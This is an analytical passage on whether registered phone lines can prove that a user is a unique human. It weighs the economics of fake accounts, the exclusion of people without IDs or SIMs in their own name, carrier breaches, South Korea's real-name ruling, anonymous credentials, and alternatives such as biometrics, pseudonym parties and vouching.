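Cheap AI pushes a site towards the bottom row because an attacker can afford more accounts. A program that fails can also try again with another number, while the number of real people who want to join stays the same. A second check helps if it catches bots that the first one misses. If it stopped nine tenths of the remaining 1,890 bots without rejecting any people, 189 would be left and the human share would rise to 83%. Attention-check questions would add almost nothing, because Westwood's AI respondent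 passed 99.8% of them.

### What one fake account is worth

The table ranks five uses by the approximate value of a fake account, lowest first. The $10 trial is invented.

| Use | Value of one fake account | Is an SMS code enough? | Is number verification enough? | Is a registered line, capped at five per person, enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing spam | about 5 cents a comment | yes, with quick bans | yes, with quick bans | yes, but stricter than necessary |
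| Online polls | cents to several dollars | no | no | only if little depends on the result |
| Limiting free trials | about $10 | only against casual abuse | usually | yes |
| Benefits and voting | $7 to $100 for a vote, often more for a benefit | no | no | no |
| Opening bank accounts | thousands of dollars | no | no | no, but useful as one signal |

Spam earns so little per message that even a small cost per account can matter. At 5 cents a comment, an account with an American number covers its 29-cent opening cost with its sixth comment, while one with a Japanese number needs about 110 comments. How well an SMS code works therefore depends on how quickly the site's moderators remove spam accounts. An account with an American number is unprofitable only if they remove it before its sixth comment.

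Online polls are vulnerable because a few votes can change the result. If 1,000 honest voters split evenly, 100 fake votes change the result to 54.5% against 45.5%, and the American codes cost $29. At the Community Notes estimate of $3 each, 100 prepaid lines would cost $300, which a campaign could easily afford. A cap doesn't prevent someone from voting five times.

Professional survey panels are better protected. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that passing a quality check once is far easier than keeping up a credible account on a panel that tracks its members' devices and behaviour over time. One of them works for Prolific, which runs such a panel, and the journal that published Westwood's article rejected the reply. Still, their objection fits the cost model because it concerns the cost of keeping up an account, whereas Westwood's experiment tested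 only the answers.

A free trial is worth more than an SMS code costs almost everywhere. Someone who wants $10 of free service will pay 29 cents for a second account, or $1.24 at the 21% success rate. The SMS code still deters people who don't know where to buy one. Number verification should stop sellers who only forward texts, although no index yet tracks what SIM farms charge to pass it. With a cap of five lines, one person can get $50 of free service in their own name, a loss most companies could absorb.

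**Votes and benefits** are worth more than a mule charges for a SIM. Chen and colleagues estimate that ordinary political advertising costs $100 per persuaded voter, assuming that advertisements work only 1% as well in real life as in their experiment. The median expert they consulted said 14%, which would lower the cost to about $7. If a registered line were the only safeguard, a campaign willing to break the law would pay less to fake a vote than to persuade a voter at either price. A monthly benefit is worth even more than a vote. Voting and benefits both need a check, in person or against a population register, that each person has enrolled only once. The phone can at most help people log in afterwards.

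Bank accounts are so valuable to criminals that the price of a line hardly matters. The rented accounts in the Nagpur case had handled an average of roughly $100,000 each. Adler and colleagues similarly argue that paid subscriptions don't deter the most profitable kinds of abuse. A bank can still check with the carrier for a recent SIM swap or a name that doesn't match, but it has to identify the customer itself.

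## People who cannot register a line

A website whose phone check accepts 95% of real people wrongly rejects one in twenty. Condition 6, that nearly everyone can get a line, in effect requires that few people be rejected this way.

Websites seldom notice when they turn away a real person who cannot register a line. The person gives up at the sign-up page, and the site may even count them as a blocked bot. Websites are more likely to hear about a fake account that gets through, because it will eventually cheat a buyer or send spam and somebody will complain.

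### How many people fail

*The Global Findex Database 2025* (World Bank, 2025) reports survey data from 2024 showing that 86% of adults worldwide owned a mobile phone. In low- and middle-income countries, 84% did, but 23% of those owners used a SIM registered in someone else's name.

How many people a check excludes therefore depends on what it asks for. The table applies the World Bank's averages to 100 adults in low- and middle-income countries:

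| What the site requires | Adults who can pass |
|---|---|
| A text message on any phone, even a borrowed one | 89 to 93 |
| A phone of their own | 84 |
| A phone of their own with a SIM in their own name | 65 |

The last row is 84 reduced by 23%. The first row is a range because the share of adults without a phone who use someone else's varies by region, from 31% to 54%. The averages leave out China and Russia, where the survey included fewer questions.

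The first two rows overstate the problem for a website. Only 67% of adults in these countries had used the internet in the previous three months, and 89% of those users owned a smartphone, so many people without a phone would not have tried to sign up. The third row matters more, because someone can be online every day using a SIM registered in a relative's name. Number verification would accept that person, but a match query on their name would not.

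Lack of ID explains only a minority of these cases. In low- and middle-income countries, 95% of adults have an ID, so at most five of the 100 adults in the table lack one. Nineteen use a SIM in another person's name, so at least 14 of them have an ID. Besides relatives who buy SIMs for others, the World Bank mentions people who buy a second-hand phone or inherit one with the SIM still in it.

In much of the world, female phone owners are less likely than male owners to have a SIM in their own name. The gap is at least 20 percentage points in South Asia, the Middle East and North Africa, and Europe and Central Asia. There is no gap in East Asia and Latin America. In the Comoros, the Republic of Congo, Morocco, Tanzania, Jordan and Nepal, more than 40% of all phone owners lack a SIM in their own name.

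The GSMA's study *Uncredentialed and Underserved* warns that people whose phone line is on someone else's contract may never fully control how they use and pay for their service. If a website accepts the line as proof of who they are, a husband or parent who cancels the contract can also lock them out of their accounts there.

### People without papers

More than 800 million people have no official proof of identity, according to the latest estimate in the World Bank's *Global progress in identification*. The estimate was 850 million in 2021 and just over a billion in 2017. Over half are children whose births were never registered.

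About 41% of adults without ID say they cannot buy a SIM. If roughly 400 million of the 800 million people without ID are adults, that is about 160 million people. The other 59% may have found a seller who doesn't ask for ID, used another document, or never tried.

*Access to Mobile Services and Proof of Identity 2021* (Yongo, 2021) reports a similar pattern in a GSMA survey of 8,000 people in Algeria, Bangladesh, India, Kenya, Mozambique, Nigeria and Pakistan, all of which require proof of identity for a prepaid SIM. Among SIM users, 82% of those with an official ID had a SIM in their own name, compared with 36% of those without. The 36% figure is uncertain because only 3% of respondents, about 240 people, had no ID, and not all of them used a SIM. The comparison for national ID cards, which is based on more people, shows that 84% of SIM users with the card had a SIM in their own name, compared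 with 56% of those without it.

Many people cannot get an ID because some of the documents needed to apply can only be obtained with one. Women's World Banking's *Why women lack ID* (2026) covers countries where women are much less likely than men to have an ID. Of the women there without one, 42% said they lacked the documents needed to apply, and 47% cited distance. Someone paid by the day may lose a day's wages by travelling to a registration office.

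Many refugees had identity documents but no longer have them. Theodorou and Yongo (2018), in *Access to Mobile Services and Proof-of-Identity*, note that people forget their documents when they flee, or lose them or have them stolen on the way. Those escaping persecution for their nationality or religion may deliberately leave them behind, because a document that reveals who they are could get them killed.

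Undocumented migrants may hold a valid passport but no proof that they are in the country legally, and many are afraid to show a carrier any documents. Privacy International lists them among the people registration excludes. Stateless people, whom no country recognises as citizens, may have no authority to apply to for identity documents.

Bangladesh enforced the rule against refugees in September 2017, when it barred carriers from selling SIMs to Rohingya who had fled Myanmar. Two years later, the regulator ordered carriers to shut off service in the refugee camps because many people there were using phones anyway, presumably on SIMs that Bangladeshis had registered. A website that looked up those lines would have found real, correctly identified subscribers who were not the people using the phones.

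An ID is not always enough either. South African law also requires proof of address, according to ITWeb Africa's *SIM registrations hold back African mobile phone take-up*. Someone in an informal settlement may have an ID card but no bill in their name to prove their address.

### Does registration slow the spread of phones?

Theodorou and Yongo found that most countries with few mobile subscribers also have many people without official ID, and they suggest a direct relationship. But poverty could cause both. Their ID data are also rough, because they use voter registration to estimate how many adults have ID, which leaves out foreigners and anyone who chose not to register.

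A better test follows the same countries over time. Jentzsch (2012), in *Implications of Mandatory Registration of Mobile Phone Users in Africa*, used data on 32 sub-Saharan countries from 2000 to 2010, a decade when most governments in the region began to require registration. The study's fixed effects model essentially compares each country with itself before and after the law. Suppose that mobile penetration (subscriptions relative to population) grew by ten points a year in one country before its law and by seven afterwards, while in a poorer country growth slowed from four points to three. The model uses the drops of three points and one point, so it doesn't matter that the second country always grew more slowly.

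Jentzsch found that registration slowed the growth of mobile penetration. A shorter article, *Registration of Mobile Phone Users in Africa Depresses Growth in Mobile Telephony* (2012), gives two likely reasons: registering takes time or money, and some people cannot produce an ID.

There are several limits on what the finding says about exclusion:

- Comparing a country with itself removes lasting differences between countries, but not changes that happened to arrive with the law. Jentzsch raises the possibility that markets were becoming saturated, which would also slow growth.
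- Most of the laws date from 2006 or later, so the data cover only their first few years.
- Subscriptions in the region grew by an average of 44% a year between 2005 and 2010, so a country could lose some growth and still gain customers quickly.
- Penetration counts subscriptions. A trader who decides not to bother with a third SIM lowers it as much as a refugee who is refused a first one.

Cost keeps many more people from having a phone. In sub-Saharan Africa, 77% of adults without a phone told World Bank interviewers that they couldn't afford the device, and in South Asia 69% did. Registration adds an obstacle for people who can pay.

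### Nigeria's cut-off

Nigeria required ID from existing subscribers as well as new ones. In December 2020 it told existing subscribers to link their SIMs to their National Identification Number (NIN). It also stopped carriers from selling new SIMs, and subscriptions fell by 15.5 million by March 2021, according to Techpoint Africa's *Nigeria has lost 15.5 million subscribers following the SIM registration ban*.

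After postponing the deadline several times, Nigeria's government ordered carriers to bar outgoing calls, starting on 4 April 2022, from lines not linked to a National Identification Number (NIN). By then subscribers had submitted a NIN for more than 125 million SIMs, and the state had issued 78 million NINs, according to the Nigerian Communications Commission's *NIN-SIM Linkage* (2022).

News outlets put the number of barred lines at 72.77 million (Osun Defender's *NIN-SIM Linkage*) or 75 million (TechCentral's *Nigeria orders 75 million phone lines disconnected* (2022)). The first figure is the 197.77 million active lines minus the 125 million with a NIN. Like the figure for Mexico's suspended lines, it counts lines rather than people. The 125 million SIMs belonged to at most 78 million people, an average of at least 1.6 lines each. At that rate, 72.77 million lines would belong to about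 45 million people, some of whom would have had another line that still worked.

MTN's chief executive, Karl Toriola, said in Ajanaku's *NIN-SIM* that the carrier had restricted 19 million subscribers and that about 8.7 million of them had submitted a NIN by 25 April. If most of those NINs were genuine, nearly half of the people MTN cut off could identify themselves within three weeks. The other 10.3 million might have been people without a NIN, forgotten spare SIMs or criminals, and MTN's figures don't separate them.

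Some of those who lost service had already complied. TheCable's *Linked but barred* describes Samson, who said he was barred even though he had linked his SIM to his NIN. "I can't reach my people in case anything happens," he told the news site. THEWILL, another Nigerian outlet, found small business owners in the same position. This can happen when two databases don't match or when nobody has processed a submission. Elena Robles, whose carrier has her surname as "Robels", would have the same problem under a system that accepts only exact matches.

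At this stage the cut-off was partial. The carrier Airtel Africa's *Nigeria NIN/SIM further update* (2022) said unlinked SIMs would lose only outgoing voice calls, although TheCable reported that people couldn't send texts either. If incoming texts still arrived, a barred subscriber could use an SMS code to open accounts online.

In the later stage, carriers deactivated SIMs without a verified NIN, so those lines could no longer receive SMS codes. Active lines fell 30%, from 219.3 million in March 2024 to 153.32 million that September, which allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2024) attributes largely to these deactivations.

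The Philippines also faced losing lines on this scale. In July 2023, 62 million lines there faced disconnection after a registration drive had signed up 105.9 million, or 63% of the total (Clark, 2023, *Philippines to cut 62M mobile subscriptions after registration drive*). Many were surely spare SIMs or SIMs used for fraud, but nobody knows how many were someone's only phone.

### One document for everything

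According to the Nigerian regulator's announcement, people also need a NIN for banks and immigration services. Someone without one can therefore lose access to several services at once, and would lose access to online accounts too if websites treated a registered line as proof of being human.

Suppose a phone company, a bank and a website each wrongly refuse 5% of people. If they rely on unrelated evidence, the chance that all three refuse the same person is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or about 12 people in 100,000. If all three rely on one document, they refuse the same 5,000 people. With unrelated evidence, more people would be refused at least once, about 14,000, but most of them would still have a phone or a bank account to sort it out with.

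Restoring a barred line is much harder for someone who has lost both their phone and their ID. The Nigerian announcement told barred subscribers to enrol at a centre and then link their number through official channels, one of which was a mobile app. Someone who has lost both may need the ID to get a replacement SIM, the SIM to receive the bank's codes, and money from the bank to pay for a new ID.

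A stranger can also gain access to the online accounts, because a site that texts password-reset codes could send them to whoever gets the number next. Losing a line with ten years of accounts attached to it may therefore be worse than never having had a line.

In the countries that Women's World Banking studied, 32% of women without an ID said they could not receive government support and 25% could not get medical care. Buying a SIM was their most common difficulty. If people had to use a phone line to prove they were human, women who were refused a SIM would lose access to job sites and online markets too.

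### What a stricter check removes

An example shows how many real people a website might lose for each fake sign-up it stops. Suppose 10,000 honest people with phones want to join a site in a country that matches the World Bank's averages. The site also gets 1,000 fake sign-ups, half from casual abusers with a second number and half from an operator who rents lines from mules. An SMS code stops none of the fake sign-ups.

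The site now requires each user's name to match the carrier's records and allows one account per person. This turns away the 2,300 honest users whose SIM is registered in another name. It also stops the 500 casual fakes, because the people behind them already have accounts. The operator's 500 fakes still get through, because each mule supplies a name along with the SIM.

| | SMS code only | Name must match |
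|---|---|---|
| Honest users who join | 10,000 | 7,700 |
| Fake accounts | 1,000 | 500 |
| Fakes as a share of all accounts | 9% | 6% |

The site has lost 4.6 real people for each fake account it stopped. That is worthwhile only if a fake account harms the site more than 4.6 times as much as an honest user benefits it. A bank could well accept that ratio, but a discussion forum probably wouldn't. The ratio would be far lower in a rich country where nearly everyone has their own phone contract.

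Some of the 2,300 will get round the rule by typing in the name of the husband or cousin who registered the SIM. Their accounts will then look like the operator's, where a stranger uses a line under somebody else's correctly recorded name. The site gets its honest users back, but it has taught them to give false details, and it can no longer treat accounts like these as suspicious.

People whom carriers refuse also buy pre-registered SIMs. The GSMA attributes this underground market to users who want to remain anonymous, including criminals, but a refugee who only wants to call home has as much reason to buy from it. Purchases by people refused by carriers help keep the sellers in business, and fraudsters can buy from the same sellers.

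### Remedies and what they cost

**Putting lines in the right name.** Most people who use another person's SIM have an ID, so the cheapest remedy for them is a free and easy way to move the line into their own name. A thief or a buyer of SIMs can use the same procedure, so carriers would need to check the new owner and get the old owner's consent. Having her name on the line also does little for a woman whose family takes her phone. When an Indian government programme gave women phones, nearly 40% of them had lost control of the device within a month, according to research the World Bank cites.

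**Accepting more documents.** Yongo reports that some countries have accepted a letter from a village chief vouching for a customer, and several governments widened their lists of valid IDs during the pandemic. As with South Korea's substitutes for the face check, impostors will choose the weakest option, and carriers have almost no way to check a letter. A refugee card can be as good as a national ID if the carrier can look it up in the issuer's records. In the many countries where shops only copy down a document's details, accepting refugee cards would barely weaken the check, because nobody verifies the other documents either.

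Women's World Banking recommends issuing more IDs through mobile registration units, lower fees and registering every birth. This does little harm to security if officials still check that nobody enrols twice, but it is slow. Adult ID coverage in sub-Saharan Africa rose from 72% in 2017 to about 80% in 2024. At that pace, closing the remaining 20-point gap would take more than 17 years.

A person who fails the full check can get a limited account. During the pandemic, Jordan's central bank let people open mobile wallets remotely with simplified checks. The number of mobile money customers there grew from 600,000 to more than a million in 2020, though many of them would have joined because of lockdowns anyway.

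A cap on what each account can do protects a site only if accounts are expensive. If Elena's marketplace let unverified sellers take at most €50 each, a thief who wanted €10,000 would need 200 accounts, and the American codes to open them would cost about $58. Holding each buyer's payment until the furniture arrives would be safer. That works whether or not the seller is identified, but sellers wait longer for their money and someone has to settle disputes. Polls and dating sites can't use this method because they have no payment to hold.

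**Vouching by other users.** A website could also let verified people vouch for those who can't pass. If each may vouch for three others, an operator who pays a mule S$20 gets four accounts instead of one, at S$5 each. The site must also stop vouched-for people from vouching in turn. Otherwise, one mule leads to 3 more accounts, then 9, 27, 81 and 243, and after five rounds the operator has 364 accounts at about 5 Singapore cents each. Sites can suspend anyone who vouches for a fraudster, but that would not deter a mule with no interest in the site. It would deter some honest people from vouching for a refugee they had only just met.

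A site can accept other proofs instead of a phone line, such as an in-person check or a government digital ID. These alternatives help most when they don't depend on the same document. If 23% of users fail a name match and 10% fail another proof, only 2.3% would fail both, provided the failures were unrelated. The failures are usually related, because a person without identity papers is likely to fail every check that requires them. In the worst case, everyone who fails the second proof also fails the first, and 10% remain shut out.

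Accepting other proofs besides a phone line also lets someone who has two kinds open two accounts, unless the site can tell that both belong to the same person. On a discussion forum, the harm from duplicate accounts is small compared with the benefit of admitting thousands of people who have no line in their own name. In an online vote, duplicate accounts would give a second ballot to the people who already have the most identification.

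## Privacy, and how other ways of proving personhood compare

Condition 7 is that proving personhood with a phone line does not expose people to tracking or reprisals. Someone can have a working line in their own name and still have good reason not to reveal it to a website.

### What a phone number gives away

Suppose Elena Robles gives the same phone number to the furniture marketplace, a dating site and a political forum, but uses a different nickname on each. Anyone who gets hold of two of the customer lists can use the number to match her accounts. Adler and colleagues criticize phone numbers for this and for not being scarce. Elena could use a new number for each site, but SIM farms also use many numbers to open accounts.

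Scrambling phone numbers before sharing them does little to protect privacy. If two companies use the same formula, the scrambled numbers match just as well as the originals. An outsider can also undo the scrambling by trying every possible number. Spanish numbers have nine digits, so there are at most a billion of them, and a machine that tries a trillion a second could test them all in a thousandth of a second.

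The carrier can record which service asked about which line and when, because it answers every number verification, swap query and match query. It also delivers SMS codes, which usually name the sender. If an intermediary such as Vonage passes on the queries, the carrier may see only the intermediary's name, but the intermediary can then keep the record. Such a record could show that a subscriber had joined a trade union's forum or a gay dating site, and where the law requires subscribers to register, it can be linked to their legal name.

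A mobile network can still recognize a phone after its owner buys a new SIM. Each handset has a permanent identifier and sends it unencrypted whenever it connects, according to *Privacy-Preserving Identifier Checking in 5G* (2025), which proposes an encrypted check instead.

### What carriers have leaked

At the end of August 2022, a hacker called Bjorka offered some 1.3 billion Indonesian SIM registration records for sale. The records allegedly included national identity numbers, phone numbers, carriers and registration dates, according to The Jakarta Post's *Ministry denies role in 1.3 billion phone numbers reported leak* (2022). The communications ministry denied that the data came from its systems. The Diplomat's *Bjorka, the Online Hacker Trying To Take Down the Indonesian Government* (2022) traces the data partly to the 2017 rule that made people register SIMs with their identity cards.

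Indonesia had about 275 million people, so the records averaged nearly five per person, and many presumably described discarded SIMs. The rest could still do great damage because they pair phone numbers with identity numbers. Someone who had this list and a forum's leaked table of users' phone numbers could identify the forum's members, even if the forum had never asked for their names.

A breach at South Korea's SK Telecom exposed SIM authentication keys, which carriers guard closely. Intruders entered its network in August 2021 and copied data from its subscriber server on 18 April 2025, according to TelecomTV's *SK Telecom fined, slammed by regulator over data breach*. The company noticed in February 2022 that hackers had reached that server but did not follow up properly. The breach affected 23,244,649 users and 25 types of data, including the keys, as Asia Economy's *SK Telecom Fined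 Record 134.8 Billion KRW* reports.

Premise 1 depends on those keys staying secret, because a thief who has one could clone the SIM. The US military in South Korea also listed the keys among the stolen data in an advisory to its personnel (USFK, *SK Telecom Breach Cyber Threat Advisory*, 2025). SK Telecom offered every customer a new SIM, which comes with a new key. The privacy regulator's fine of 134.8 billion won ($97.2 million) was its largest ever, but it came to about $4 per user. The company has since sued to overturn the fine, according to a news report posted by USTR, the American trade office.

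The country's other two big carriers have also had breaches. In 2023 the regulator fined LG Uplus over nearly 300,000 leaked records, after an intrusion that began in June 2018 and went unnoticed for more than four years (IAPP's *PIPC fines mobile company KRW8 billion following data breach* (2023)).

The attack on KT did more direct harm to customers. Hackers copied the credentials of lost KT femtocells, small base stations that improve reception indoors, into their own devices. Nearby phones connected to these devices, which let the hackers intercept payment codes sent by text or voice call. They combined the codes with victims' names, sex and dates of birth to make payments. The regulator, the PIPC (2026), found that the leak affected 16,647 subscribers, of whom 368 lost a total of about 240 million won, or about 650,000 won each on average. It fined KT 54 billion won in July and accused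 the company of obstructing the investigation, partly by deleting logs.

The SMS version of South Korea's identity check asks for the same details and a texted code. The PIPC doesn't report that the hackers used this information to open accounts, but they had what they needed to do so. All three breaches hit companies that also verify people's identities online.

### The South Korean court ruling

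A government can ask who wrote something, so reprisals don't require a leak. South Korea's real-name rule required large websites to verify everyone who posted and to keep the identity data until six months after the post came down, or indefinitely if the post stayed up. The rule covered 35 sites in 2007 and 146 in 2011.

Three people who had been unable to comment anonymously on YouTube and two news sites challenged the rule, as did an online newspaper. The Constitutional Court of Korea unanimously struck it down on 23 August 2012. An English translation of the ruling appears as the court's *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5, Paragraph 1, Sub-paragraph 2* (2023).

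The communications regulator had argued that the rule did not restrict anonymity much, since websites never published the names. The judges replied that people who don't know exactly what is illegal will keep quiet if they must first identify themselves. They also found that the rule achieved little:

- The regulator's own research did not show that defamatory or insulting posts had fallen significantly.
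- Users could move to foreign websites, and social networks were exempt.
- Someone who used another person's name and resident number was still hard to trace.
- Police could already trace most offenders through their internet addresses, and websites could remove illegal posts.

The court also objected that foreigners and Koreans abroad without a resident number could not post at all, which fails condition 6.

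Later rulings define the limits of that judgment. In January 2021 the court struck down a similar duty on news sites during election campaigns (*Case on Real-Name Verification on Internet During Periods of Election Campaigns* (2021)). In 2022 it upheld identity checks on public institutions' own message boards by five votes to four, according to Choi's *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*. Korean websites still use phone-based identity checks for other purposes. The court objected to the state making people identify themselves before they speak, so its reasoning would apply most strongly to a law that required carrier checks on social media, and less to a shop that chooses to check its sellers.

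### Making the carrier's answer anonymous

A carrier could confirm that someone is a registered subscriber without telling the website who they are or learning which website they use. Cryptographers have studied such anonymous credentials since the 1980s. For Elena, one would work like this:

1. Her phone generates a secret number and stores it in the SIM or another protected chip.
2. The carrier verifies the line through the SIM's challenge and response and checks that Elena has no credential yet. It then signs a statement that whoever holds the secret is a registered subscriber. A technique called blind signing lets it do this without seeing the secret.
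3. When Elena joins the forum, her phone calculates a tag from the secret and the forum's name.
4. The phone sends the forum the tag and a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces the forum that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. The claim is "a carrier has signed my secret, and I made this tag from it".
5. The forum checks the proof with the carrier's public key, without contacting the carrier, and stores the tag. If Elena tries to open a second account, her phone can only produce the same tag, and the forum refuses.

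Adler and colleagues sketch a variant in which the issuer publishes a list of public keys, and each holder proves that they have the private key to one of them.

Small numbers show how the tags work. Take only the remainder after dividing by 23, and let Elena's secret be 7. Suppose the forum's name translates to the number 4 and the marketplace's to 3. Her tag at each site is the site's number raised to the power of her secret:

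- **Forum:** 4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 8.
- **Marketplace:** 3⁷ = 2,187, which leaves 2.

Her phone must now prove to the forum that it holds the secret number behind the tag 8. It picks a random number, say 5, calculates 4⁵ = 1,024, and sends the remainder after dividing by 23, which is 12. It then derives a challenge by scrambling the values involved, so that it can't choose a convenient one. Suppose the challenge is 3. The reply is the random number plus the challenge times the secret, 5 + 3 × 7 = 26. The remainders of powers of 4 repeat every 11 steps here, so the phone can subtract 22 and send 4.

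The forum calculates 4⁴ = 256 and 12 × 8³ = 6,144. Both leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 23, so the forum accepts that the phone knows the secret. The random 5 keeps the reply from revealing the 7. With numbers this small, the forum could find the 7 by trying every possibility, but real systems use numbers far too large for that. A further part of the proof, left out here, shows that the carrier signed the same secret.

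In *simTPM* (2019), a SIM card does this kind of calculation, with a separate tag for each service. Other problems have held anonymous credentials back, including the difficulty of cancelling them at scale and of tying them to the hardware of ordinary phones, according to *Bringing data minimization to digital wallets at scale with general-purpose zero-knowledge proofs* (2023). If Elena's credential were not tied to her phone, she could sell a copy of her secret, and the buyer could use it on every site she had not joined.

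Lost phones are an even harder problem. If Elena's credential expired every month to limit theft, and her phone made a new secret at each renewal, she would also get a new tag each time and could open twelve accounts a year on the same forum. If she kept the same secret, she would need a backup in case she lost her phone, and she could sell that backup. South Korea's duplicate sign-up identifier avoids this because it is based on a resident number, which outlasts any phone, but it gives people less privacy.

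### What anonymity repairs

An anonymous credential prevents sites from linking a person's accounts by phone number. The forum and the marketplace hold different tags that they cannot match, and a leak from either does not reveal anyone's number. The carrier also no longer receives a query for each sign-up.

The carrier can still see which sites a phone visits over mobile data. *Pretty Good Phone Privacy* (2020) describes a network that would prevent this. Every subscriber's SIM has the same identifier, and the phone proves separately that it may use the service, so the carrier can account for users without knowing who they are. A government with a SIM registration law would probably not accept that design, because police could no longer link a line's traffic to a name.

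The credential doesn't strengthen the other premises. If a shop assistant registered a SIM under an invented name, the carrier would sign a credential for a person who doesn't exist. A customer with lines at three carriers could get three credentials. Marta could rent out her credential as easily as her SIM. The register would also remain in place, so another breach like SK Telecom's would be just as harmful, and thieves with stolen SIM keys might enrol in their victims' names.

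Anonymity also makes SIM farms harder to catch. When each verification passes through the carrier, a SIM that joins 300 websites in a week stands out. With an anonymous credential, the carrier can't see those 300 sign-ups, and they can't be linked to one another. The marketplace would also lose the name it wants in case the furniture never arrives, unless the system let a court order reveal it, which would bring back some of the risk of reprisals. An anonymous credential therefore suits a forum better than a marketplace.

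### Government documents

Ford rated the main alternatives to phone lines for proving personhood on inclusion, equality, security and privacy. Adler and colleagues discuss limiting credentials through identity documents, biometrics or networks of people who vouch for each other.

Identity documents are better than phone lines for counting people, because a state usually tries to give each person only one of each kind. AI can easily fake a photo of an ID card, but many passports contain a chip with data that the issuing state has signed, including the holder's face. A generated image can't reproduce that signature. Adler and colleagues note that other organisations could build zero-knowledge proofs on these chips, which would let a person prove they have a valid passport without showing it.

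Ford is more sceptical. An official can take a bribe, and nothing guarantees that someone with one documented history doesn't have another. Ford thinks that ruling this out would take something like an "identity inquisition committee", which liberal democracies would not tolerate. Proofs built on the chip would partly answer Ford's privacy objection, but not the objection about people without papers.

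### Irises and faces

Biometrics are the best way to detect that somebody has already enrolled, but this check is harder than unlocking a phone because an issuer has to compare each newcomer with everyone enrolled, not with one stored template. Ford gives false-match rates of one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 for the technology in India's Aadhaar system, which has more than a billion people enrolled. At one in 100,000, an honest newcomer's iris would match about 10,000 strangers. If both irises must match and the errors are unrelated, the expected number falls to about 0.1.

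Aadhaar uses two irises and ten fingerprints for this reason, and flags a possible duplicate only when enough of them match. According to Ford, a fraudster could exploit the threshold by registering invented prints along with one or two real ones. The fraudster would need a dishonest operator or control of an enrolment device. An AI system can't do this remotely if the issuer scans people in person, but a selfie taken at home gives much less protection.

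People can also sell IDs based on biometrics, as the trade in World IDs showed. Leaks are worst for biometrics because irises can't be replaced, whereas SK Telecom could send out new SIMs. Ford rates biometrics the strongest of the established methods on equality but a definite failure on privacy.

### In-person gatherings

Ford prefers "pseudonym parties", which need no documents or biometrics. People gather in an enclosed space before a fixed deadline, and the organisers close the entrances. As each person leaves, a scanner records one code from their phone, and nobody can re-enter. The organisers publish the list of codes, and anyone who attended can check that it has one code per person. Events in different towns have the same deadline, so no one can attend two. The resulting tokens expire at the next event.

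Ford gives this method full marks on all four goals, but has been proposing it since 2008. It protects best against AI, which can't attend in person. It is weakest against the sale of tokens, because an operator can pay people to attend and hand theirs over, much as Idena's operators did online. Ford suggests giving each attendee a private moment to prepare a vote that a buyer can't verify, but that protects ballots better than social media accounts.

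The logistics are also difficult. If 50 million adults each took five seconds at the scanner, a country would need about 69,000 scanning lines to finish within an hour. Countries manage similar crowds in elections, but over a whole day and not several times a year. Nobody has tested the method on that scale.

### Vouching

In a vouching network, people already in the system confirm that a newcomer is real. Ford argues that vouching is good at showing that someone has a quality, such as being a pianist, but bad at showing that they lack one. Elena's colleagues, choir and cousins could each honestly vouch for her under a different name, because no group would know about the other two. To check that she had only one identity, they would have to spy on her.

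Software can look for clusters of fake accounts connected mainly to each other. But Ford points out that attackers avoid detection by befriending real users, many of whom accept almost any request. AI agents that can keep up a friendly conversation for a week make that easier. Vouching also shuts out people with few contacts. One reviewer of BrightID, an app that uses vouching, complained that it was hard to find people to connect with.

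### Six measures

The table compares the five methods. It assumes the usual form of each, without an anonymous credential on top.

| Method | Counts each person once | Resists sale | Resists AI impersonation | Coverage | Privacy | Independence from one issuer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier line | poor: several lines each | poor: S$10 to S$30 a SIM in Singapore | good for the SIM, weak for remote registration | 65% of adults in poorer countries have a phone with a SIM in their own name | poor | several carriers, often one state ID behind them |
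| Government ID | good, apart from duplicates and second nationalities | poor: owners can lend it | good with a chip, weak with a photo | 95% of adults in poorer countries, though many cards have no chip | poor | poor |
| Iris scan | very good | poor, but one sale per person | good with a supervised scanner | nearly everyone in principle, few scanners in practice | poor, and a leak is permanent | usually one operator |
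| In-person gathering | good if all events share a deadline | poor: people can attend for pay | very good | anyone who can travel at the right time | very good | good |
| Vouching | poor | poor | weakening | people with enough contacts | poor: reveals friendships | good |

All five methods do poorly at preventing the sale of credentials, because each checks the person only once, before any sale. Carrier lines and vouching are the worst at counting each person only once, but a carrier line is the only method that already works through the phone with almost no effort from the user. Cryptography can improve privacy for phone lines, identity documents and iris scans, but it can't improve how well any method counts people, which depends on what happens at enrolment.

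### What users say they want

Ide and Sharma (2025) interviewed 23 people in October 2024, nearly all in the United States and Europe. They asked which proof of personhood participants would want to use for six services, including banking and background checks.

People preferred a government ID for every service except social media and AI chatbots. For chatbots they preferred a phone number, followed by an iris scan. They trusted governments most as issuers overall, followed by nonprofits, but some interviewees accepted private companies for social media and chatbots. One said a state credential for social media would add "another layer of surveillance". Another would have had to travel to reach an iris scanner.

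The sample is small and unusual, with 87% holding a degree and 65% having a background in technology. People who lack an ID or use a relative's SIM might answer very differently. Still, the interviewees' choice of a phone number for chatbots is sensible, because they give up little by using one and a chatbot company that only wants to slow down abuse doesn't need to know that each user is unique.

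### Does a second proof add anything?

Several interviewees wanted two proofs instead of one because they thought faking both would be harder. That depends on whether both proofs rely on the same document, as does the chance that an honest person fails every check. If 10% of impostors pass each check, 1% pass both when the checks are independent, but close to 10% do when the same forged card fools both.

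A carrier line and a government ID often depend on the same document. In Mexico and Indonesia, registering a line requires the national identity number, so a website that asks for both is largely checking the same document twice. South Korea's face check compares the customer with the photo on their ID, so any fault in the ID also affects the check. Ford notes that offices usually issue new documents on the strength of older ones, so a single corrupt clerk can issue a birth certificate that someone then uses to get an ID card, a SIM and a bank account.

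Checking the line as well as an ID does add evidence that someone controls the phone number at the time of the check. Someone with a stolen photo of Elena's ID card would also need her phone or a SIM swap to answer the challenge to her SIM. This protects Elena from an impostor but does little against a mule, who has both an ID and a phone and will lend them together.

Requiring a second proof rarely improves counting either. If a site requires a phone line and an iris scan, and allows one account per iris, someone with ten lines gets one account, just as they would if the site required only the iris scan. The scarcer proof sets the limit, and here that is never the line. The line only adds to the price, so an operator who pays $30 for an iris scan and $15 for a mule's SIM pays $45 per account instead of $30.

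Requiring both also shuts out honest users. If a name match rejects 23% of them and another check rejects 5%, the two together reject between 23% and 28%, depending on how much the groups overlap. Unless a single zero-knowledge proof covers both, the site also ends up with a record linking a phone number to an iris, which is worse for privacy than either alone.

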